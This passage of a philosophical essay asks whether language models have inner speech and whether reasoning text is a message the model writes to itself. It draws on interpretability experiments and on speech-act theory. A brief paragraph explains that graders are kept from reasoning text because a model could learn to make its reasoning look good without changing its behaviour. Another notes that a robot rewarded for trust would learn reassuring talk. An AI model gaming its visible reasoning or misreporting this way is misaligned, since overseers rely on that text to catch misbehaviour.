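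When Mann and Gregory asked the model whether it had inner speech, it said it did, and gave the last thing it had said to itself as "What is the best way to solve this problem?" A model trained on human writing would probably say this whether or not it was true, so they also set it tasks. In one, it had to give only the last word of the answer it would otherwise have given, which a person would do by saying the rest silently. It correctly gave "Armstrong" for the first man on the moon. But it gave "Bells" instead of "sleigh" for the second line of "Jingle Bells", and "Hover" instead of "riding" for the second line of Gerard Manley Hopkins's poem "The Windhover". Both wrong answers come from the end of the title. Mann and Gregory speculate that the model might have said "Jingle" silently before it wrote "Bells", but they note that it may just have picked a prominent word.

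The model answered correctly that "dog" rhymes with "log" and "wood" with "could", but it denied that "wasabi" rhymes with the invented word "vitabi", or "shorten" with "lorten". Its explanation was that the vowel in "shorten" is "o" while the vowel in "lorten" is "o". Yet when asked for a rhyme for "lorten", it gave "forten".

A model could get the real words right without doing anything like saying them. "Dog" and "log" share their last two letters. The endings of "wood" and "could" are spelled differently, but the words appear together in verse and rhyming dictionaries, so the model could have stored the fact that they rhyme. Invented words are a better test because nobody has written about them, and the model got those wrong. Even a correct answer about "lorten" would have been weak evidence, since the rhyme is clear from its spelling. A harder test would use invented words that rhyme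 but have differently spelled endings, such as "frate" and "smait", though a model might pass that too by applying rules about how English spells its sounds.

Mann and Gregory found "at best mixed evidence" of inner speech, which they had thought extremely unlikely from the start. They conclude that we should be very reluctant to attribute inner speech to something we know to be an advanced autocomplete system. That conclusion is too quick, because knowing that a system predicts text doesn't tell us how it does so. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves also only predicted what came next, and it had something like a board inside it. Mann and Gregory are right, though, that conversation is a poor way to find out whether a model has inner speech. They couldn't look inside the model because OpenAI hadn't published it, but researchers at Anthropic can look inside their own company's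 models.

### A word held in mind

A person can copy a sentence about a painting while thinking about aquariums. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can do something similar.

To recognise aquariums in the activations, he first gave the model the prompt "Tell me about aquariums", recorded the activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words. This left a vector, a long list of numbers, that captured what was particular to aquariums. He then told the model to write a certain sentence while thinking about aquariums. At each token of the sentence he measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. He compared this with the similarity when he told the model not to think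 about aquariums, and with the similarity to the vectors for unrelated words.

Every model represented a word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it a little when told not to, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to the level of unrelated words by the last layer, where the network settles on its next token, so the model seems to have held the word in mind without becoming more likely to write it. In the older Claude 3 models, some of the representation remained at the last layer.

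The word might have stayed in the activations regardless of the instruction, because the prompt contained it. Lindsey checked this with prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", and the difference between the positive and negative versions shrank or disappeared. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. So the models respond to being told what to think about, although later work at Anthropic found that mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly.

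The experiment doesn't show that the model held a word. The vector comes from a model that is about to talk about aquariums, and it may stand for fish, glass and water as much as for the word "aquarium". A person copying a sentence can also think about aquariums by picturing a fish tank, without using inner speech.

### Words the network is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model could put into words. At each token, a network keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, and the version in the last layer determines the next token. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to this list in a middle layer would alter the last layer's version, at that token and at later ones. A single prompt would mix up the network's general readiness to say a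 word with the demands of that prompt, so they averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(middle layer, token t), for t′ at or after t

Here h is the list of numbers, and J is a table of average effects, with one table for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the network's own last step, which turns the result into a probability for each token:

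readout = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the table the network normally uses to score possible next tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. This tool is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table like J. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these word directions, usually at most 25, can account for. It makes up at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

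In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly". A person would reach nine and then seven a moment later, whereas the model went from one to the other across layers within a single forward pass. Copying also interfered less with the silent arithmetic than reciting the days of the week interferes with a person's memory of a phone number. But the model had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic when it also had to hold an unrelated concept.

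When writing rhymes, a network can use a word before it writes it. Anthropic's 2025 circuit study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme word before writing the line that ended with it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night", and it continued, "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The researchers then measured how much of the activations lay along the direction for "fight" and moved that amount to the direction for "light". The model now ended the line with "morning light". The change began at "coming", the word before the rhyme, so the plan must have been guiding the words that led up to it. This is a single couplet, but they tested the same kind of swap more widely on facts. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to get from webs to spiders, and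 "spider" appeared in the lens. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space affects the model's answers more than the rest of the activations do. For each unspoken concept, they built a vector from prompts that implied it in different ways. They then split the vector into a part that word directions could account for, which held about 10% to 15% of its variation, and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. Swapping the remainder worked in only 6% when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

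The model doesn't need the J-space for everything. When it read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Removing the ten most active word directions at each token left it about as good as before at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but much worse at analogies, translation and questions like the one about the spider.

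Without those word directions, Sonnet 4.5 kept far more of its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. People similarly go back to talking aloud when a sum is hard. But the J-space doesn't seem to come from training in writing out steps, since a version of the model trained only to predict text already had it.

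### Words or concepts?

Anthropic named the J-space's role after global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised brain processes run without our awareness, and that we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, including the neuroscientists who developed one version of the theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". The finding favours their own theory, so they aren't neutral, but they list several differences from the brain. For example, the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops of activity, while a forward pass runs in one direction only. People also seem to hold three or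 four things in mind, compared with about 25 active word directions in the model. That gap may be smaller than it looks, because many of the 25 are facets of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any moment.

A person's workspace can hold a toothache or a picture of the kitchen as well as inner speech, and Gurnee and colleagues say that human conscious thought mixes words with other things. The comparison therefore depends on whether the contents of the model's workspace are words. The lens can't answer that by itself, because it has one direction for each token and can only return words. If the network used wordless concepts throughout, the lens would still return a list of the nearest words. A concept with no single-token name shows up in pieces, such as "prompt" and "injection", and the researchers can't make sense of some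 readouts.

"Spider" could therefore be either the English word or the idea of a spider. In another experiment, the model had to give the opposite of 小 ("small") in Chinese. The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and when the researchers swapped them for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). Gurnee and colleagues say the model in some sense "thinks in English". The model might instead have a concept of bigness that it uses in every language and that lies closest to the English word because so much of its training text is in English.

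Dehaene and Naccache describe activity along the word directions as "spiky", mostly weak with occasional strong peaks, which is what they would expect of a continuous system that imitates separate symbols. They connect this with their view that the human workspace runs on a quasi-symbolic language of thought. This comparison favours concepts over inner speech, because such a language is much closer to Fodor's Mentalese than to an inner voice.

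The couplet is harder to explain if the network plans without words. "Battle" means nearly the same as "fight", but it doesn't rhyme with "night", so a plan for the end of that line has to specify a particular word. The sound may be stored somewhere else in the network, but the representation the researchers swapped was specific to the word "fight", not just the idea of fighting.

The lens finds separate words rather than sentences, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. Gurnee and colleagues think the network may impose some grammar on them that their method can't detect. Mann and Gregory's definition requires inner speech to have linguistic structure, so on present evidence the J-space doesn't meet it. Vygotsky would have been more lenient, because he thought mature inner speech keeps very little grammar. But even condensed inner speech can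 join words, as when the woman at the stove leaves out the milk and silently says "boiling over".

### Reasoning in vectors

Some researchers have deliberately tried to remove the words. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which skips the token and feeds the last layer's vector of numbers straight into the next pass. They adapted the staged training that Deng and colleagues had used to remove written steps, but replaced each removed step with a few of these vectors. On a logic task that required searching through many connections, their small model did better than one that wrote out its steps, but it did worse on grade-school word problems. One advantage of a vector is that it can keep several possibilities open where a written word would commit the model to one.

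Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) later took a different approach. Their model can run the same group of layers many times before it produces each token, so it can do more work on a hard problem without writing more. In both designs, this intermediate work produces no text for a person to read.

The closest thing in people is unsymbolized thinking, which Vicente and Martínez-Manrique explain as speech that stops at the message, before the words. Coconut fits this description well, because the vector it passes on is the one an ordinary model would use to choose its next word. It may stop fitting during training, since nothing then keeps the vectors near any word the model could have chosen. The evidence also differs, because we know about unsymbolized thinking from what people say afterwards, while Coconut was never trained to report what its vectors contained.

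### Does any of it pass the test?

The first half of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition requires inner speech to occur in a natural language or represent its words. This rules out Mentalese, and also Coconut's vectors unless someone shows that they stand for words. The spider is doubtful for the same reason. The planned rhyme has a good claim to meet this requirement.

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence. "Bridge" appeared in the lens anyway, and so did "damn". Across 40 such concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the version of the model trained only to predict text. It never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Of their findings, this sounds most like a person muttering in her head, because "damn" is a comment on the task and not a step in it. But they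 have not shown that failing to suppress the concept caused the "damn". The model might link the word with being told not to do something, whether or not it obeys.

The other half, that inner speech is often open to introspection, is harder to meet. The model needs its own access to its internal states, even if researchers can also read them with a lens, just as a woman would still know her silent words in her own way if a scanner could read them. Lindsey's best evidence for such access comes from an experiment in which he told the model that he might inject a thought, added a concept's vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to notice one in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before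 it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own answer. Zakharova's objection to the elephant sentences, that any reader could have drawn the same conclusion, therefore doesn't apply.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a variant of the experiment, injecting directions for single words from the lens, and the model named the injected word in most trials. It seldom named the concept when they injected only the part that lay outside the J-space. The words the network is ready to output are therefore largely the ones it can report, as the encyclopedia's test would require.

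A 20% success rate is not "often", and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. An injected thought is also an odd thing to ask about, since it is unrelated to what the model was doing. Longer and more vivid reports are worse evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 described its own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language, but its description of a stranger opening a letter also became flatter. That part of the network seems to supply language for describing anyone's experience.

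The planned rhyme can fairly be called "inner speech" only if the model can tell that it has planned it. An experimenter could stop the model after "The soldier marched into the night", ask which word it has in mind for the end of the next line, and compare its answer with the word the lens shows. Many models would guess "fight" or "light" from the first line alone, so the answer would be evidence only if it matched the lens more often than another model's guess from the same line, or if it changed when the experimenter secretly swapped the planned word.

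## Is reasoning text a message the model addresses to itself?

People describe much of their silent speech as if it had a listener. They ask themselves whether it will rain, tell themselves to do the dishes and promise themselves a coffee afterwards. Geurts (2017), in *Making Sense of Self Talk*, takes these expressions seriously. In one example, a mother tells her small son not to touch the toaster. When he later feels drawn to it, he says "Don't touch the toaster!" to himself and leaves it alone. He is using an order, which people normally address to somebody else, to control his own behaviour. If reasoning text is a message the model addresses to itself, the model does something similar when it writes a line of reasoning for a later forward pass to read. But philosophers disagree about whether even the boy is communicating with himself.

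### What could anyone tell herself?

Most theories treat communication as passing on information that the speaker has and the hearer lacks. "Well done!" tells a friend that she did a good job. If someone says it to herself, she passes on something she must already have believed in order to say it, so Geurts concludes that on these theories all talk to oneself is redundant. Deamer (2020), in *Why Do We Talk To Ourselves?*, sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

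1. People talk to themselves.
2. People know what they mean to communicate.
3. What people say to themselves informs them about what they mean to communicate.

The third claim comes from a tradition started by the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a speaker mainly gives the hearer information about the speaker's own mind.

Geurts rejects the third claim. He thinks people talk to themselves to take on commitments, so the boy by the toaster needn't be learning anything. Deamer rejects the second, arguing that people are partly blind to their own minds and often find out what they mean by saying it. One objection is that people notice at once when they have said the wrong thing, which suggests that they knew what they meant. Deamer replies that someone who fumbles a request for more champagne can tell what she meant from other clues, such as her thirst and her empty glass. She also accepts that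 much self-talk involves no intention to communicate. For example, "Ouch!" shows that a person is in pain without describing the pain.

Jorba thinks a person can sometimes have a definite thought without words, know what it is, and still gain something by putting it into words, much as naming an emotion can help someone who already feels it. In such cases, information passes between stages of one person's speech production, not between two people.

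Gregory objects that a conversation needs two parties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he relies on Grice's view that conversations are cooperative, and argues that a person can't cooperate with herself. Gauker avoids the objection by requiring only that one remark prompt another that is useful in the circumstances, which a person's silent remarks can do. Edouard Machery and Frankish suggest instead that different parts of the brain use inner speech to communicate with one another. Geurts rejects this kind of explanation because parts of a mind don't promise, ask or give orders. He argues that whatever passes between them isn't the activity that the boy learned from his mother.

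### Silent speech as action

The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle studied speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as asserting, asking and promising. On Searle's account, someone who asserts that the shop is shut vouches for it to a hearer who, as far as she can tell, doesn't already know. Speaker and hearer both rely on shared conventions, and it is hard to see how one person could take both roles. Sam Wilkinson holds that a speech act expresses a mental state, so an assertion expresses a belief and a question expresses a desire for information. His account doesn't require a hearer, so a silent "the shop is shut" can be an assertion.

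If Wilkinson is right, a line of reasoning text is an assertion when it expresses something like a belief in the network, so two lines that look the same can differ in whether they are assertions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated the square root of 0.64 as 0.8, the 0.8 could express a belief about the value. The 0.8 in the cosine problem seems less like an expression of belief, because the model worked backward to it to make the answer come out right. But even a line that expresses a belief need not be a message, because Wilkinson's account doesn't require anyone to read it.

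Gregory also argues that most inner speech isn't action, so it can't consist of speech acts. People usually can't give a reason for a silent remark, don't control it and don't try to produce it. The words "boiling over" just come to the woman at the stove. Frankfort disagrees about the inner speech people use to make up their minds, arguing that a person can reach a decision by silently saying things, just as she can light a room by flicking a switch. She doesn't need a separate intention behind each sentence.

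Munroe argues in *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language* that people may not intend to produce the words of their inner speech, although theories of speech acts usually assume that speakers intend to produce their words. People can silently rehearse what they will say aloud, and they use inner speech to catch errors while they talk. They can't plan or correct inner speech in the same way, because there is no "inner-inner speech".

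Reasoning text may meet this requirement more easily than inner speech does. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its couplet about the soldier, the planned rhyme affected the words leading up to it. If models plan some of their reasoning sentences this way, the activations play a role like inner speech in a person about to speak.

Frankfort's argument applies less well to models. Developers reward a model for correct answers, so it learns to write the kind of sentences that have led to them. The sentences therefore serve a purpose, but only as a bird's song serves to attract a mate, which doesn't require the bird to intend anything.

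### Who writes to whom?

If reasoning text is a message, it needs a sender and a receiver. The obvious candidates are two successive forward passes. They use the same parameters, so they have the same knowledge and abilities, and the later pass differs only in having one more token to read. But a pass is an odd sender, since it doesn't choose the token that gets written. No single pass writes "47 × 6 = 282" either, because each pass contributes only one token.

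If the sender and receiver are the whole model at two different times, reasoning text is closer to a note a person leaves herself. A man who writes "bins" on his hand on Wednesday night sends a message that he receives on Thursday morning, and it is useful because he may have forgotten by then. A model reasoning about one question usually doesn't need such a reminder, because its earlier text is still in the context window. The comparison works better when a model starts again. Buckner describes Reflexion, a method in which a model comments on how its attempt at a task went and stores the comments. If the attempt failed, the model can read them when it tries again.

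Machery and Frankish's proposal suggests that the sender and receiver could be parts of a system. These parts could be layers of the network in a single model, or separate programs that exchange text in a larger system, as in the robots discussed below.

### What the next pass learns from 282

The sender of an ordinary message has information the receiver lacks. When a model writes 282, it is not obvious what information the next pass lacks. That pass reads the same question and earlier lines and can use the activations stored from earlier passes, so the text isn't the only channel between steps.

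However, a later pass can use those activations only in layers above the ones that produced them, because each layer works on the results of the layer below it, both for its own token and for earlier ones. If the network computes 282 only in its last few layers, a later pass can pick up the result only in its own last few layers, which leaves little of the network to add it to 1410. Once the model has written 282, the figure enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can work on it.

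Machery and Frankish's proposal has a fairly exact counterpart in a model. Late layers pass results to early layers through the text because they lack a good internal connection, and a similar lack leads the man in Dennett's story to ask himself a question aloud. But Geurts's objection applies here too, because layers don't assert or ask anything. Similarly, when a schoolchild carries a 6 from the units column to the tens column, we wouldn't say that one column has sent the other a message.

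The written token does contain one piece of information that no earlier pass had, which is the choice made by the routine that picks tokens. The amount of information depends on how predictable the choice was:

information in a token = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the network gave the token, and the result is in bits. If the network gave 282 a probability of 0.99 (treating the figure as a single token), writing it adds about 0.01 bits. If the network gave each of four continuations a probability of 0.25, choosing one adds two bits, as much information as two coin tosses.

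Deamer's reply to the puzzle applies best to the unpredictable choices. In the binary digits problem, for example, the choice to convert the number to decimal was not fixed until the sampling routine picked the opening words of sentence 13. Because models generate text this way, they cannot fully predict what they will write next. But Deamer's speaker learns something about her own mind, whereas the next pass only receives the result of a weighted random draw. Grice's kind of communication requires a sender who means something, and although the network set the odds, nobody meant to communicate the outcome.

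### Commitments on the page

Geurts's account doesn't require reasoning text to give the next pass new information, because a commitment can bind someone who already knows about it. A man who tells himself on Sunday that he will mow the lawn learns nothing new, but he has committed himself to doing it. Deamer describes how Geurts applies this to different kinds of speech act. The examples of reasoning text in this table are lines a model might write.

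| Said to oneself | What the speaker commits herself to | A similar line of reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll mow the lawn" | Mowing it | "I'll convert the number to decimal" |
| "It snowed in April" | Acting on the premise that it did | "47 × 6 = 282" |
| "Shall I go to the shop?" | Settling whether to go | "Is 20 right?" |
| "Walk the dog!" | The goal of walking the dog | "Check the leading zero" |

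Deamer finds this account of inner speech as self-commitment convincing for promises and orders but strained for other cases. Someone who silently asks "What time do I need to pick up the kids?" is probably trying to remember the time, and a diner who thinks "This meal is horrible" hasn't obviously committed himself to doing anything. She also asks why people would need words to commit themselves when it seems they could just decide. She answers that people who have to keep a commitment need to know they have made it, and they find out by talking to themselves.

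Harris, in *Intention and commitment*, suggests that Geurts's private commitments are just beliefs and intentions, or at least the side of them that concerns what a person ought to do. If so, the theory may add little to the claim that people believe and intend things. The party guest's "I won't go" shows the appeal of Frankish's related account of inner speech. Having said this to himself, the guest can treat the matter as closed and stop thinking about Henry.

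There is some evidence that what a model writes constrains what it does next. In the binary digits problem, the model announced a conversion and then carried it out. This is weak evidence of commitment, because a system that continues text will tend to follow an announced plan with its usual next steps. It is more interesting that the model rechecked when the result conflicted with its earlier answer of 20, because a person who had vouched for 20 would do the same.

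In other experiments, the reasoning text had little influence on the model. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested sometimes ignored an error in an earlier step and still answered correctly, so a written statement didn't always commit them to its consequences. When Esakkiraja and colleagues altered activations to flip a model's choice about using a tool, the reasoning text often justified the new choice, so in those cases the choice seems to have determined the text. Buckner adds that early language models switched back and forth between incompatible opinions if a user kept telling them they were wrong, which is evidence against their having commitments of any kind, although he allows that newer models may be more stable.

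Commitments in reasoning text can also be very short-lived. OpenAI's models lose their hidden reasoning between steps of a conversation. A model might decide in its reasoning to keep all its answers short, but be unable to read that decision when the next question arrives. A person who forgot her promises to herself as soon as she spoke to someone else would gain little by making them.

A plan can also affect later text without binding the model. A woman who tells herself she will phone her mother and then doesn't has failed to do what she set herself to do, but if a model writes a plan and does something else, the plan may just have had little influence. To look for commitment, an experimenter could insert a plan that the model wouldn't have chosen, such as solving the multiplication by repeated addition. The model might follow the plan, drop it without comment, or say that it is abandoning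 it for a quicker method. The last response would look most like commitment, because people who feel bound by a plan tend to acknowledge giving it up. But writers often announce a change of method out of politeness to readers, and the model might just have picked up that habit.

### Outside readers

Models learned to write from texts that people wrote for other people, so their reasoning contains phrases like "let's check this," which a teacher would write in a worked solution. But a phrase can be worded as if to a listener without being addressed to anyone. Geurts borrows an example from Gregory about a politician who rehearses a speech on neglected roads in her head, then breaks off to remind herself to speak to her listeners directly. She addresses the reminder to herself, but while she imagines the speech, she isn't speaking to anybody. A model's "let's check this" may likewise be addressed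 to no one.

Training could give the reasoning text an audience other than the model. During reinforcement learning, automated graders, which may be language models, score what a model produces. If they also scored the reasoning text, the model would learn to write reasoning that scored well, and it would be fair to say that the text was partly for the graders. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders are not given the reasoning text. Broadly, this is because a model whose reasoning is graded could learn to make it look good without changing what it does, and the text would then be less useful to people who read it to catch misbehaviour.

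Hiding the reasoning text from graders doesn't remove every outside influence on it. The model learned the style of human writing before reinforcement learning began. The same network also writes the answers, which graders do see, so habits that improve an answer's score may spread to the reasoning.

Some designers have wanted people to hear a machine's inner speech. *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020) proposed a robot that could talk to itself out loud, so that people working with it could follow what it was doing and judge how far to trust it. This is a sensible aim, but if engineers rewarded the robot for winning people's trust, it would learn to say reassuring things.

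Vygotsky found that young children talked to themselves less without an audience. An experimenter could run a similar test on a model by telling it in some trials that a supervisor will read its reasoning, and in others that software will delete it unread. If the text changed, it would be sensitive to its supposed audience. However, the model might write whatever a person in the described situation would write, which is also a weakness of the study in which GPT-4o played a small child.

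### An inner voice for a larger system

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner suggests using a language model as one part of a larger system, in which it would do for the other parts what inner speech does for a person. It could describe the situation in words, set goals, and keep the system's attention on them. A child uses words in this way when she recites a rhyme about rabbit ears to guide her hands as she learns to tie her shoes. Buckner doesn't think a language model could have a mind on its own, partly because it mixes the writing of millions of people with different opinions.

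His main example is Inner Monologue, a 2022 robot system from Google in which programs and people added sentences to a single text that a language model read. In one simulated test, yellow, red and blue blocks each began in a bowl of their own colour, and the instruction was to move them all into mismatching bowls. One program described the scene in words. The language model wrote out which bowl each block should go in, then proposed a step, such as putting the yellow block in the blue bowl. Another program reported whether the step had worked, and the cycle continued until the goal was complete. In another test, the researchers made a block too heavy to lift and gave the system a hint that this was why it had failed. The model proposed finding a lighter block.

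The information puzzle disappears in this system because the program that describes the scene has information about the blocks that the language model lacks until a sentence about them arrives. The written goal also constrains what happens next, because the system keeps checking the blocks against it. Text in this robot is therefore much more plainly a message than 282 is. But it is less like talking to oneself, since the programs resemble a building crew keeping in touch by radio. Geurts's complaint about replacing self-talk with talk between parts of the mind fully applies here.

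Buckner could reply that a person is also made of parts, and that what matters is whether the words help those parts work together. Carruthers once similarly suggested that silent sentences combine the results of separate mental systems. Buckner leaves open whether the parts of an artificial system will understand the shared text well enough for it to count as reasoning, or whether the system will need further parts to check the text and decide what to believe.

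Another of his examples separates private and public speech. Researchers at Stanford put 25 characters run by ChatGPT in a simulated town. The characters talked to each other publicly, and each also had a private text that the researchers called its inner voice. The researchers could write in this text to give a character new goals. If someone else could write a person's inner voice, she would have good reason to ask whether it was still her own.

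Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, gave designers that power on purpose. Their system, MIMIC, learns to copy people's behaviour from recordings. Most systems of this type learn to go straight from a situation to an action, which makes it hard to capture the fact that people in the same situation do different things. MIMIC puts a stage of inner speech in between:

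p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) p(m | s) dm

Here s is the situation, a is the action and m is the inner speech. MIMIC first generates inner speech for the situation, then chooses an action that depends on both. The formula averages over all possible inner speech, so the same situation can lead to different actions. For training, an existing vision-language model described the recorded behaviour in words. MIMIC then learned to produce its own inner speech from what it had recently seen and done, renewing it at fixed intervals. A designer can also supply the opening inner speech to choose how the robot will behave, without recording new examples.

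Trivedi and colleagues drew on Vygotsky's idea of condensation in training MIMIC to compress its recent history into a short code, from which it generates its inner speech. They report that MIMIC copied human behaviour more closely and with more variety than other methods on a set of robot tasks, and often had a higher success rate. It also scored better than other methods when paired with simulated human partners in a two-player cooking game.

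The formula isn't specific to language, though, because m could be any hidden variable that affects behaviour, such as a mood. The link to speech comes from the verbal descriptions used in training and from the designer's ability to type instructions. A typed instruction such as "move left first" is a message in the full sense, but it comes from the designer, not the robot. When the robot generates its own inner speech, the stage that produces it and the stage that picks the action are again two parts of one machine.

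### What would separate a message from a thought?

Changing 282 to 292 can't separate the message and thought readings, but knowing whether the content existed before the model wrote it would help, because a message has to be about something the sender already had. If researchers could find 282 in the activations before the model wrote it, the model might have written the figure to deliver a finished result. If they found no trace of a plan until the words had settled it, the model had nothing to deliver, and the writing was part of the thinking. Sentence 13 in the binary digits problem looks like a case of the second kind, although its first few words may have settled the plan and the rest may have passed it on.

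Researchers could also test whether the source of a line affects how often the model checks it. When a friend says that 47 × 6 is 282, a careful person decides whether to check it by how good the friend is at arithmetic. She doesn't normally judge a thought she is having by how reliable its source is. An experimenter could put the same wrong figure in a model's own reasoning, in a user's message and in a calculator program's output, and count how often the model rechecks it. The model might check its own figures more often than the calculator's and less often than the user's. If altering the activations that mark a line's source also changed how often the model checked it, this would be good evidence that the model reads its own text as one source among several. A person can doubt her own earlier note in the same way, which is why notes count as messages even when the sender and receiver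 are the same person.

Someone writing a message also usually considers what the reader will lack. Suppose an experimenter asks a model to calculate 47 × 36 and tells it that the question will vanish from its context window after its first line of reasoning, so it will have to continue from its own text. If the model works as usual, it will write "47 × 30 = 1410", and nothing in its context will then show that it still needs 47 × 6. A model writing for its later self would add "still to do: 47 × 6, then add".
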